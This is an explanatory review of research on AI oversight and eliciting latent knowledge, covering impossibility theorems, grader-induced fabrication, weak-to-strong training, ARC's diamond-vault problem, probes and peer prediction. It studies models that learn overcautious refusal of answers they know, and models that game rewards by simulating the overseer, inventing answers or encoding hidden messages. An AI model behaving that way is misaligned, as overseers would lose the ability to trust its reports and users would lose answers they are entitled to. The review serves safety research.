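Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove two theorems about overseers who see only a model's text. They call a model honest, with margin ε, if it has at least a 1 − ε probability of answering correctly when a question has a verifiable answer, and at least the same probability of abstaining when it has none. Their example question is what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study exists in world A, but there is no such researcher in world B.

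The first theorem concerns a model that sees only the question.

1. Its reply depends on the question alone, so the probabilities of its replies are the same in both worlds.
2. To be honest in world A, it must state the study's conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. To be honest in world B, it must abstain with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. It can't do both at once, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But 2(1 − ε) exceeds 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the model would need 180%.

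This is correct but limited in scope. A real model's weights depend on its training data, which in world A might include the study. Models trained in the two worlds could therefore differ, and each could be honest in its own world. The theorem matters for facts that left no trace in the training data, such as a study published later. Mason and Anand remark that it still holds when a system looks things up internally, as long as the system outputs only text. That seems wrong, because step 1 fails if the search returns different documents in the two worlds.

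In the second theorem, the model can see documents, and the problem arises in training instead. The overseer can do only a limited amount of checking. If a reply can be checked within that limit, the overseer learns the result. Otherwise, it sees only the question and the reply.

1. Take a plausible reply that is too expensive to check in either world.
2. The overseer then sees exactly the same thing in both.
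3. The reward depends only on what the overseer sees, so it is the same too.
4. The expected change to the model is therefore the same, and nothing in the reward favours giving the reply in world A and abstaining in world B.
5. Honesty requires exactly that difference in behaviour, so no algorithm that optimises this reward can converge to it.

Mason and Anand also observe that, in practice, overseers who can't check an answer usually prefer a plausible one to an abstention, so training on their judgements tends to reward fabrication.

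The theorem assumes that learning depends only on the overseer's observation. A real model also reads the documents and gets rewards on other questions that are easy to check. Those rewards might teach it to answer when the documents support an answer and abstain when they don't, and it might then do the same on hard-to-check questions. The theorem rules out a training signal on the hard-to-check questions themselves, but only experiments can show whether anything carries over from the easy ones. Mason and Anand also restrict the theorem to checks made while a system is in use, because they say people who prepare training data can take as long as they like. That assumption is generous for forty thousand lines of code, and the argument about rewards applies to training wherever the checking budget still runs out.

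Adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on, because later judges can't recover a distinction that the first never received. A judge who goes back to the source can recover it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and then answered that the cost could not be determined. A language-model judge that saw only the answer found no fault in three separate runs, because the false claim looked like appropriate caution. When the same judge also got the passages, it flagged the answer because one of them gave a price range per square foot.

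Acting on such a judge's feedback can make a system's work worse. In a test of instruction following, Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its work using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of requirements the work met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%.

### What passed from judge to model in 814 training runs

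Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested directly what a model learns from its grader. They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing. The graders included an answer key, five language-model judges of roughly the same size as the trained models, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, a judge that could see the reference answer, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers chose.

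Verdicts on single answers had almost no effect on other questions. One artificial grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary formula with no visible pattern. After the students were trained on its verdicts, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers on the training questions, because they had memorised which answers it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

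Yue and Vance found that training on correct verdicts did little better than a simple rule for untrained students, which was to sample 32 answers to each question and abstain on the questions where the answers agreed least. On a scale from 0 to 100, training with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, training with Sonnet 0.3 above, and training with the judge that saw the reference 1.0 above. Neither gain was distinguishable from zero. When they tracked the answers question by question, the graders' knowledge accounted for about one corrected answer in a hundred.

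A grader's treatment of a whole kind of question did spread. With default settings, a judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of answers, and its students learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold for acceptance until each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. Llama's Qwen judge then rejected any answer it rated below about 98% likely to be right, including "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it rated at 96%.

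Llama's training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. It answered twelve correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. At that rate, a correct answer earns 0.08 on average and abstaining earns 0.5, so the reward favours abstaining. Llama also abstained on new questions. After training, it refused 98% of the 187 questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, including those about Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, but it still answered almost every question about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

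To test whether those twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections, changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers, and trained the students again. Each percentage is a share of the former-state capitals that the student had known.

| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
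| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The top row shows the effect of general strictness alone. The rest of the effect comes from a few of the 750 labels. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, changing the twelve verdicts raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

The students also turned differences in how often a judge rejected right answers into something close to a rule about when to refuse. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. The refusals also extended beyond capitals. Students of the strict judges refused most questions about which country a place is in, even when their answers had been almost perfectly consistent and correct before training.

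The figures a developer would normally watch don't reveal any of this. Per 100 new questions, students of the strict judges refused 25.5 answers they had known, while students whose grader rejected right answers at random, and who abstained equally often, refused 26.6. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the problem, because the judges shared the pattern. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and students trained on its verdicts refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals.

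In a check on trivia questions, the Qwen judge could itself answer 67% to 81% of the questions on which it had rejected a correct answer. An overseer reading the trained model's "I don't know" would take it for ignorance, even though the model still knows the capital and the judge probably does too.

Yue and Vance then tried a grader with no knowledge of its own. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key; otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. These are the results for Llama on the dataset that contained the capitals.

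| Grader | Score on new questions | Former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Llama's own majority answer | 82.9 | 11% |
| Qwen judge, default setting | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, strictest setting | 69.0 | 98% |

Over six combinations of student and dataset, the majority answer scored only 0.2 points below the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. It did badly in one combination, Qwen on the TriviaQA dataset, where the student was often consistent and wrong. An answer there was right half the time only when 29 of 32 samples agreed, so a threshold of 20 rewarded many mistakes. A threshold of 27 fixed this, but finding the right threshold requires true answers to a sample of questions.

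This reward keeps a model from abandoning answers it already gives consistently. It can't correct a consistent mistake, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that training without labels may pick up some feature other than truth that is more prominent in the model. The 98% may also not carry over to code review, because the evidence comes from short factual questions and small models, which a penalty held close to their original behaviour. In one attempt on a different task, the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so Yue and Vance couldn't tell whether the effect would occur there.

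### When errors average out

The main reply to these arguments is based on the fact that overseers usually do better than an even split. Suppose an overseer labels programs correctly 60% of the time and the mistakes fall at random. By the earlier formula, the best report is 59.8% for a program that is 99% likely to be buggy, and 40.2% for one that is 99% likely to be sound. Reading every report above 50% as "buggy" and the rest as "sound" gives the right answer for about 99% of these programs, although the overseer was right about only 60%.

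A second overseer labels 90% of programs correctly, which makes it more accurate than the first, but it gives worse training on timing faults. It always passes programs whose only fault is one of timing, like the function that reads a value too early, so q is zero for them. A model that can recognise a timing fault therefore gets its best score by reporting that such a program is sound.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the hopeful case with a small language model as the overseer. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap the larger model recovered between its supervisor's performance and what it would have achieved if trained on correct labels. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half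 the gap on language tasks. Rewarding GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But on the task closest to oversight, training a reward model on the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, the larger models usually recovered only about 10%.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already represents the task well, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. Training on the labels works less well if the model can also easily represent the supervisor's mistakes. In a simplified experiment, they kept the supervisor's accuracy the same and changed the pattern of its errors. Students did far better than their labels when the errors were random, and barely better when they could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. In another test, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question so that the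 student could easily copy it. The recovered share fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence reward, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

In the main experiments, however, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues caution against relying on this result for what seems a good reason: language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may predict a person's mistakes much better than those of a small model.

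Later work supports the division between random and predictable errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the probability that a model spread over it and all the possible wrong ones, with 50% meaning no preference. For a model with 86 million parameters, the share was 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one consistent false rule. A different single false rule, which spoiled only one step, did leave a preference for the truth. Yue and Vance's runs show the same division. When they placed wrongful rejections on recognisable kinds of question, 77% to 87% of the effect carried over to new questions, compared with almost none when no visible feature marked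 the rejected questions.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also construct two worlds in which every prediction by supervisors and students is identical, yet training on a given supervisor's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. Some correct labels can tell these worlds apart, but no amount of unlabelled data can. More labels from the same supervisor are no substitute for correct ones, since *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) shows that a student of a biased teacher can keep the teacher's error even with abundant data.

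The best recovery so far also depended on correct labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to search for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap, against 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that scored them against the true labels, which an overseer who can't judge the answers doesn't have. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

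An overseer's ignorance usually produces systematic errors. Someone who has never learned about timing faults will miss nearly all of them, and a capable model can learn this pattern from the labels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator's mistakes during training are learnable in this way, every agent that meets the paper's definition of robustly capable will report the evaluator's verdict instead of the truth.

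## Reporting what the model believes or what the overseer would believe

If developers tried to keep the overseer's mistakes out of training by using only questions that the overseer answers correctly, two very different models would get perfect scores. A **direct translator** answers with what it believes, and a **human simulator** answers with what the overseer would conclude. Their answers differ only when the model knows something the overseer doesn't, and the training questions include no such cases.

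### Facts that help prediction but that nobody can check

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, a forum post, imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions accurately. They also want it to explain why the planets move as they do. They can check its predictions by observing the planets, but because they don't know the laws, they can reward an explanation only for being short and plausible. This trains the model to write explanations that sound right to people.

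In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called such facts **inaccessible information**. A model may learn them because they help it predict things that people can check, but people have no reliable way to reward it for reporting them. For example, what Alice is thinking is inaccessible, even though people can check what she will say. How much money someone really has is similarly harder to check than what their bank statement shows.

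One commenter doubts that the model would have discovered Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted the positions of stars without them. The objection is fair, because a model that predicts accurately may still lack the particular fact the overseer wants.

The post concludes that people can't establish a model's honesty by testing it from outside and suggests designing AI systems from first principles instead of searching for ones that score well. Christiano replied that search was far outperforming design in AI.

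### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a concrete problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far to predict the footage that would follow a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

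Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might end with a fake in place of the diamond, and the footage would look perfect. But if a predictor gets this footage right by predicting that someone will swap the diamond, it has the information that the diamond is gone.

Developers could therefore add a reporter, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

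Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator finds the diamond among these points and converts its position into a human category, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator ignores these variables and calculates what a person who watched the predicted footage would believe.

| Who knows? | Example | Direct translator | Human simulator |
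|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer and model | The diamond is in plain view and nobody has touched it | "In the vault" | "In the vault" |
| Only the model | A robber has swapped the diamond for a fake between two frames | "Not in the vault" | "In the vault" |
| Only the model | A program has a bug that the model has noticed | "99% likely to be buggy" | "50% likely to be buggy" |
| Nobody | Tomorrow's coin toss | "50% heads" | "50% heads" |

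The agreement in the last row depends on the overseer understanding coins. If the overseer believed in lucky coins, a human simulator would answer according to that belief.

Because the human simulator gives 50% for both the program and the coin, its answers are as ambiguous as the overseer's own grades. They depend only on the overseer's information, O, so a report R from a human simulator has I(Y;R|O) = 0 and closes none of the knowledge gap. (They could still save a busy overseer some reading, by giving the conclusion the overseer would have reached after studying all the evidence.)

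If the labels contain predictable mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them. If they contain none, the two reporters tie, and the result depends on which one training finds more easily.

### Answers that vary without knowledge

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for ways to train a direct translator, and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sort most of them into families and give a counterexample to each. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge".)

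One family of proposals starts from two situations with identical footage. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. A human simulator gives the same answer in both situations because the footage is the same, while a direct translator gives different answers because the predictor's internal state is different. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state.

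But a reporter can earn this reward without translating anything. It can work out which situations the overseer would consider possible and pick one of them, using the predictor's internal state as a random seed (an arbitrary number that determines a program's "random" choices).

Such a reporter, applied to the batch of programs, half of which are buggy, might convert the internal state into a number, then report a bug in the function that saves files if the number is even and report that the program is sound if it is odd. These answers vary as much as correct answers would, with one bit of entropy each, but they are right only half the time and their mutual information with the truth is zero. Repeating the question doesn't reveal the problem, because the same internal state produces the same answer.

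When the overseer is certain, the reporter has only one situation to pick, so it answers correctly. It therefore gets every question the overseer can check right, and invents details only where the overseer is unsure. An overseer who took varied, specific answers as proof that the reporter knows what happened would be wrong in those unsure cases, where the overseer most needs the proof.

Asking about coin flips might catch a crude version of this reporter, since a confident "heads" would show that it was guessing. But a reporter that models the overseer well would answer "nobody can know" whenever the overseer already believes that, and would still invent answers to questions the overseer wrongly believes someone could answer.

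Other contestants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers might be useless for this, but a reporter can use its answers as a code. Suppose the overseer is unsure about ten yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" with 90% probability. Honest answers carry at most 0.469 bits each, or 4.69 bits in total. If the reporter ignores the questions and uses "yes" and "no" as code symbols, it can send 10 bits.

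Requiring the answers to be consistent with one another makes such a code harder to use. ARC's counterexample is that some answers can still vary without causing an inconsistency, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A developer can leave out irrelevant questions like this one, but the answer to whether someone has tampered with the camera may be able to vary just as freely, because the footage doesn't settle it. ARC considered this counterexample a substantial extra assumption, and gave prizes to proposals that no other counterexample could defeat.

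### Better labels and preferences between reporters

Christiano and colleagues tested their own proposals with a game in which a "builder" suggests a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it could fail.

The first approach was to collect labels that a human simulator would get wrong. A person could operate the vault, trick the other people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would give the wrong label and be penalized. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred would get every label right and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

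AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but the breaker's reply is similar. The reporter could simulate the best-informed human the assistants can produce, and the predictor might still have learned something that is impractical to teach. People might instead adopt the predictor's representation of the world, but it may contain nothing that corresponds to a "diamond", in which case they couldn't use it to write labels about diamonds.

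The other approach is meant to make training produce the direct translator even though both reporters fit the labels. The last row of the table comes from the prize contest.

| What training prefers | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reporters | A human simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning | With a large, alien predictor, translation can be even more complicated |
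| Fast reporters | A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating the human may be easy on the training questions |
| Reporters that use early steps of the prediction | A human simulator needs the finished footage | A robber disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, so what people will believe is settled before the truth is |
| Reporters that work with few predictors | A human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with many | A simulator can memorise its own predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
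| Reporters whose answers are consistent across cases | A human simulator treats each case separately | A reporter can learn to satisfy whatever checks people apply |
| Reporters whose answers change smoothly with the predictor's state | A human simulator's answer flips when a robber's screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |

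These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. ARC wanted a method that would work however the predictor reasoned, so one coherent story of failure was enough to reject a proposal. Christiano and colleagues found some of their counterexamples less convincing than others. They thought a clever choice of training questions might make speed decisive, and they called their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible.

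### What the impossibility theorem proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, which are networks with arrows running from causes to effects. The variables include facts about the world, the model's answer and its reward. Arrows into the answer come from whatever the model observes.

In the paper's example, a model reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. The developers have the same measurements, but nobody has recorded whether the sun was shining. Sunshine is a **latent variable**, a fact relevant to the answer that the overseer cannot observe directly. The model can make a good guess about it because it affects the measurements. But the developers can't base the reward on something they don't observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

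The paper calls an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the value to which the model assigns the highest probability. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest even when their mistake leads to a wrong call.

This definition lets a model with limited information be honest, but it omits information an overseer needs to tell ignorance from unpredictability. A model that puts the chance of a bug at 51% and one that puts it at 99% would both honestly answer "buggy". For a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" are equally honest. The paper acknowledges that a questioner might want the model's probability instead, which would require a different definition of honesty.

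Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. The model's observations must determine the answer with probability 1, and the model must be capable enough that its picture of the world is very accurate. It then assigns the true answer a probability above one half, so its best guess is always right. The theorem doesn't apply to tomorrow's coin toss, because nothing the model can observe determines the result.

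Theorem 5.1, mentioned earlier, concerns overseers who make learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if the verdict the model should expect differs from the answer it should consider most probable. Suppose overseers pass 60% of programs with timing faults, and the model gets a reward of 1 for matching the verdict. A model that is certain a program has a timing fault earns 0.6 on average by answering "sound" and 0.4 by answering "buggy". If overseers passed only 40% of these programs, the honest answer, "buggy", would earn more despite their mistakes.

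Theorem 5.2 covers overseers who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof has four steps.

1. In training, the overseer's verdict always matches the answer that the evidence best supports. Rewarding honest answers and rewarding agreement with the overseer therefore favour exactly the same behaviour.
2. Consider a model that aims to agree with the overseer in every situation. Its behaviour in training is optimal.
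3. In a new situation where the overseer would be wrong, this model gives the wrong answer that the overseer would give.
4. If the training method is indifferent between models that do equally well in training, it may produce this one.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. The paper calls a method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Given this assumption, the proof only has to show that a human simulator is among the models with perfect scores. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one, and a method that produced an honest model 99 times out of 100 would still count as a failure.

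The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on a model's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest model. Theorem 5.2 doesn't prove this, because training that rewards only behaviour need not be indifferent between the two reporters. Gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm, starts from a model that has already learned a great deal and tends to find simple solutions first, so it might reliably favour one of them. ARC's counterexamples suggest that which one it favours could change as predictors become larger and less like human reasoners, so a result on today's models might not hold for later ones.

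The theorem also assumes, as Shannon's entropy does, that everyone makes the best possible use of their information. It therefore applies to the forty-thousand-line program only if the model has information the overseer lacks, such as a crash log. It doesn't cover an overseer who has the same information but lacks the time or skill to find the bug.

Developers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by designing training to favor direct translators, or by collecting reliable labels for every kind of case in which the overseer would otherwise be wrong. They can also examine the model's internals instead of relying on its answers.

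### Reading the truth from a model that gives false answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". When an addition prompt contained "Bob", for example, the model was trained to treat a sum as right if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models, one for each combination of 12 sets of questions and eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters.

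In the main test, the researchers copied the overseer's situation by training probes only on Alice's easiest questions, where people could check the answers, and then applying them to Bob's hardest questions. The best type of these probes distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

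In Alice's prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either one. This is the same ambiguity as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator. When the researchers applied the probes to Bob's prompts, those on the middle layers mostly detected the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes detected the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer that gives a strong signal.

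Two probing methods for finding truth without labels did worse with more training data. Each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but they recovered only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tried probes and prompting methods on political statements, and most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. Another test mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed true answer. No method reliably gave correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and value judgements scores in between, as a good method would.

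That failure matters here because Mallen and colleagues used only questions with definite answers. A probe that works well on such questions might still produce a confident score on a question nobody can answer. An overseer would then take that score as evidence that the model knew the answer.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word by examining the model's internals, but methods that didn't use the internals also worked. The result is encouraging for finding simple secrets, but it doesn't show that examining the internals was necessary.

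### Asking whether a prediction has its usual cause

A warning that something is unusual could help an overseer even if they don't know the right answer. In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed looking for such warnings instead of training a reporter. Developers would first collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything. They would then use the predictor's internal workings to explain why it predicts a steady image of the diamond in these cases. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms.

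They would then check whether this explanation still holds in a new case. If a robber has swapped the diamond for a perfect copy, the image stays the same, but only because the robber made the copy to match. The method would flag this case even if no human understood the robbery. However, ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and said there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

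Mallen and colleagues tried a much simpler version of this. They recorded the outputs of the probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95.

Part of this score may come from the names in the prompts. On three sets of questions where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob, the detectors still mostly scored between 0.7 and 0.9, so they may have been reacting to something other than false answers. They scored higher on the other sets, often close to 1.0, which suggests that they also detected the change in behaviour.

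### Telling the model how good its overseer is

Some contestants in ARC's competition suggested labelling each training example with the quality of the overseer who judged it. A model trained this way might learn how judgements change as overseers become more careful, and developers could then ask it to predict how a better overseer than any they have would judge.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They put a description of the evaluator in each training prompt and, after training, replaced it with a description of a better evaluator. In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named each article's point of view in the prompt. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which had not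 appeared in training.

In their second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point and approving it earned s points. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so evaluators with s above 1 rewarded the model more for approving a wrong sum than for rejecting it. For the test, the label described an evaluator with no suggestibility.

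| Measure | Original model | Trained without labels | Trained with shuffled labels | Trained with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong sums approved | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Shuffled labels didn't help, so the improvement came from matching each description to the right evaluator, not from the extra text. But correct labels undid just under half of the damage from biased training, and the original model, given the same instruction to be unbiased, was more even-handed than any of the trained ones. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles graded the results, which may have affected the scores. On addition, the method worked in six of nine training runs, but in the other three the model kept approving wrong sums.

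The addition experiment was also easier than the overseer's real problem. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong sum earned more than approving it, so half of the range of s rewarded the right behaviour. The researchers could calculate these rewards because they knew the correct sums. An overseer who can't find timing faults can't offer such rewards for programs that contain them, however carefully the prompt describes the overseer's weaknesses.

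ARC raised a related objection in 2022. A model trained on judgements labelled with the overseer's quality may learn to predict what an overseer of each quality would say. Training doesn't determine how the model will respond to a label describing someone better than any real overseer. Given the label "an evaluator who never misses a bug", it might report every bug it knows about, or it might imitate a very careful person who doesn't know about timing faults.

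## Comparing the answers of several models

An overseer who can't judge a model's answer can put the same question to a second model. If both models know the answer, they should agree more often than the overseer's own information would explain. If the outcome is pure chance, they know nothing that could make them agree. **Peer prediction** turns this idea into a score. A model earns points when its answer helps predict what other parties will answer, so nobody needs to know the truth to award them. (Pair prediction, described earlier, makes a similar comparison within a single model.)

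### A hundred programs and a hundred coins

Suppose two models each judge whether 100 programs are buggy. Half of the programs are, and the overseer gives each one a 50% chance of being buggy. Each model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so we should expect 82 matches. If both models instead predict 100 coin tosses that will happen tomorrow, and each answers "heads" half the time at random, we should expect 50 matches, give or take about 5.

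The raw count of matches can mislead. Two models that each say "heads" 90% of the time, choosing the exceptions at random, will also match on about 82 of 100 tosses. The overseer has to subtract the matches expected from how often each model gives each answer.

| 100 questions | Expected matches | Matches expected from habit alone | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, each model right 90% of the time | 82 | 50 | 32 |
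| Coins, each model says "heads" half the time | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Coins, each model says "heads" 90% of the time | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| Coins, both models say "heads" if the coin's serial number is odd | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The serial-number rule gives the largest excess in the table, even though neither model has any information about the tosses. An excess shows that the answers have a common source, which could be the truth or a shared quirk. A lack of excess is also ambiguous, because two models that can't follow the code would guess and match on about 50 programs.

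The models' answers can also match because of something the overseer already knows. If the overseer knows that a careless team wrote some of the programs, both models may call those programs "buggy" for that reason alone. Matches should therefore be counted only among programs that the overseer can't tell apart.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's **Bayesian truth serum**, published in 2004, is a way to score survey answers that nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

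log₂(actual share ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

This favours honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. A reviewer who notices a fault learns that it is noticeable, and should expect more reports of it than a reviewer who saw nothing would. Reviewers should therefore expect their own honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that honesty is a Nash equilibrium in a large group of Bayesian reasoners who start from the same beliefs, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

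Suppose 30 of 100 reviewers find a bug in a program and expect 30% of the group to answer "buggy", while the other 70 answer "sound" and expect only 10% to answer "buggy". The geometric mean of the predictions for "buggy" is 13.9%, but 30% chose it, so it scores 1.11 bits. "Sound" scores −0.25 bits, because 70% chose it and the geometric mean of its predictions is 83%. A majority vote would pass the program, but a later rule by Prelec and colleagues would pick "buggy" because it is "surprisingly popular", meaning that more reviewers chose it than the group predicted.

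That rule needs a minority that knows the truth and knows that the majority will get it wrong. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models rarely provide such a minority. They asked five open models each yes-or-no question 25 times at each of two randomness settings, and compared five ways of combining the answers. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On other datasets it did no better than chance, so an overseer couldn't just reverse the rule.

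They also asked about events that took place after the models' training data ended. None of the five methods beat chance, yet the models' answers were positively correlated with one another. An overseer who took that agreement as a sign of knowledge would have been wrong.

### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Their method needs at least two models that answer the question, and an "expert", a separate model that may be much weaker. The expert states how likely the second model (the target) is to give its answer, first without seeing the first model's answer (the source) and then after seeing it. The source earns

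log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

Every model is used in turn as the source for every target, and the method adds up the scores over all targets and experts. The expert gets a log score for its predictions, so it does best by stating its real probabilities.

In the batch of programs, an expert with only the overseer's information starts with a 50% estimate that the target will answer "buggy". If the source answers "buggy", the expert should raise that estimate to 82%. The source then gains 0.71 bits if the target gives the same answer and loses 1.47 bits if it doesn't.

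| What the source does while the others stay honest | Average score, programs | Average score, fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its own answer | 0.32 | 0 |
| Says "impossible to determine" | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the opposite of its own answer | −1.08 | 0 |

Unlike training on an unsure overseer's labels, this score rewards a model for reporting a bug it has found. For a coin toss, an expert who knows the coin is fair keeps their estimate at 50%, and a model gets no reward for confidently answering "heads".

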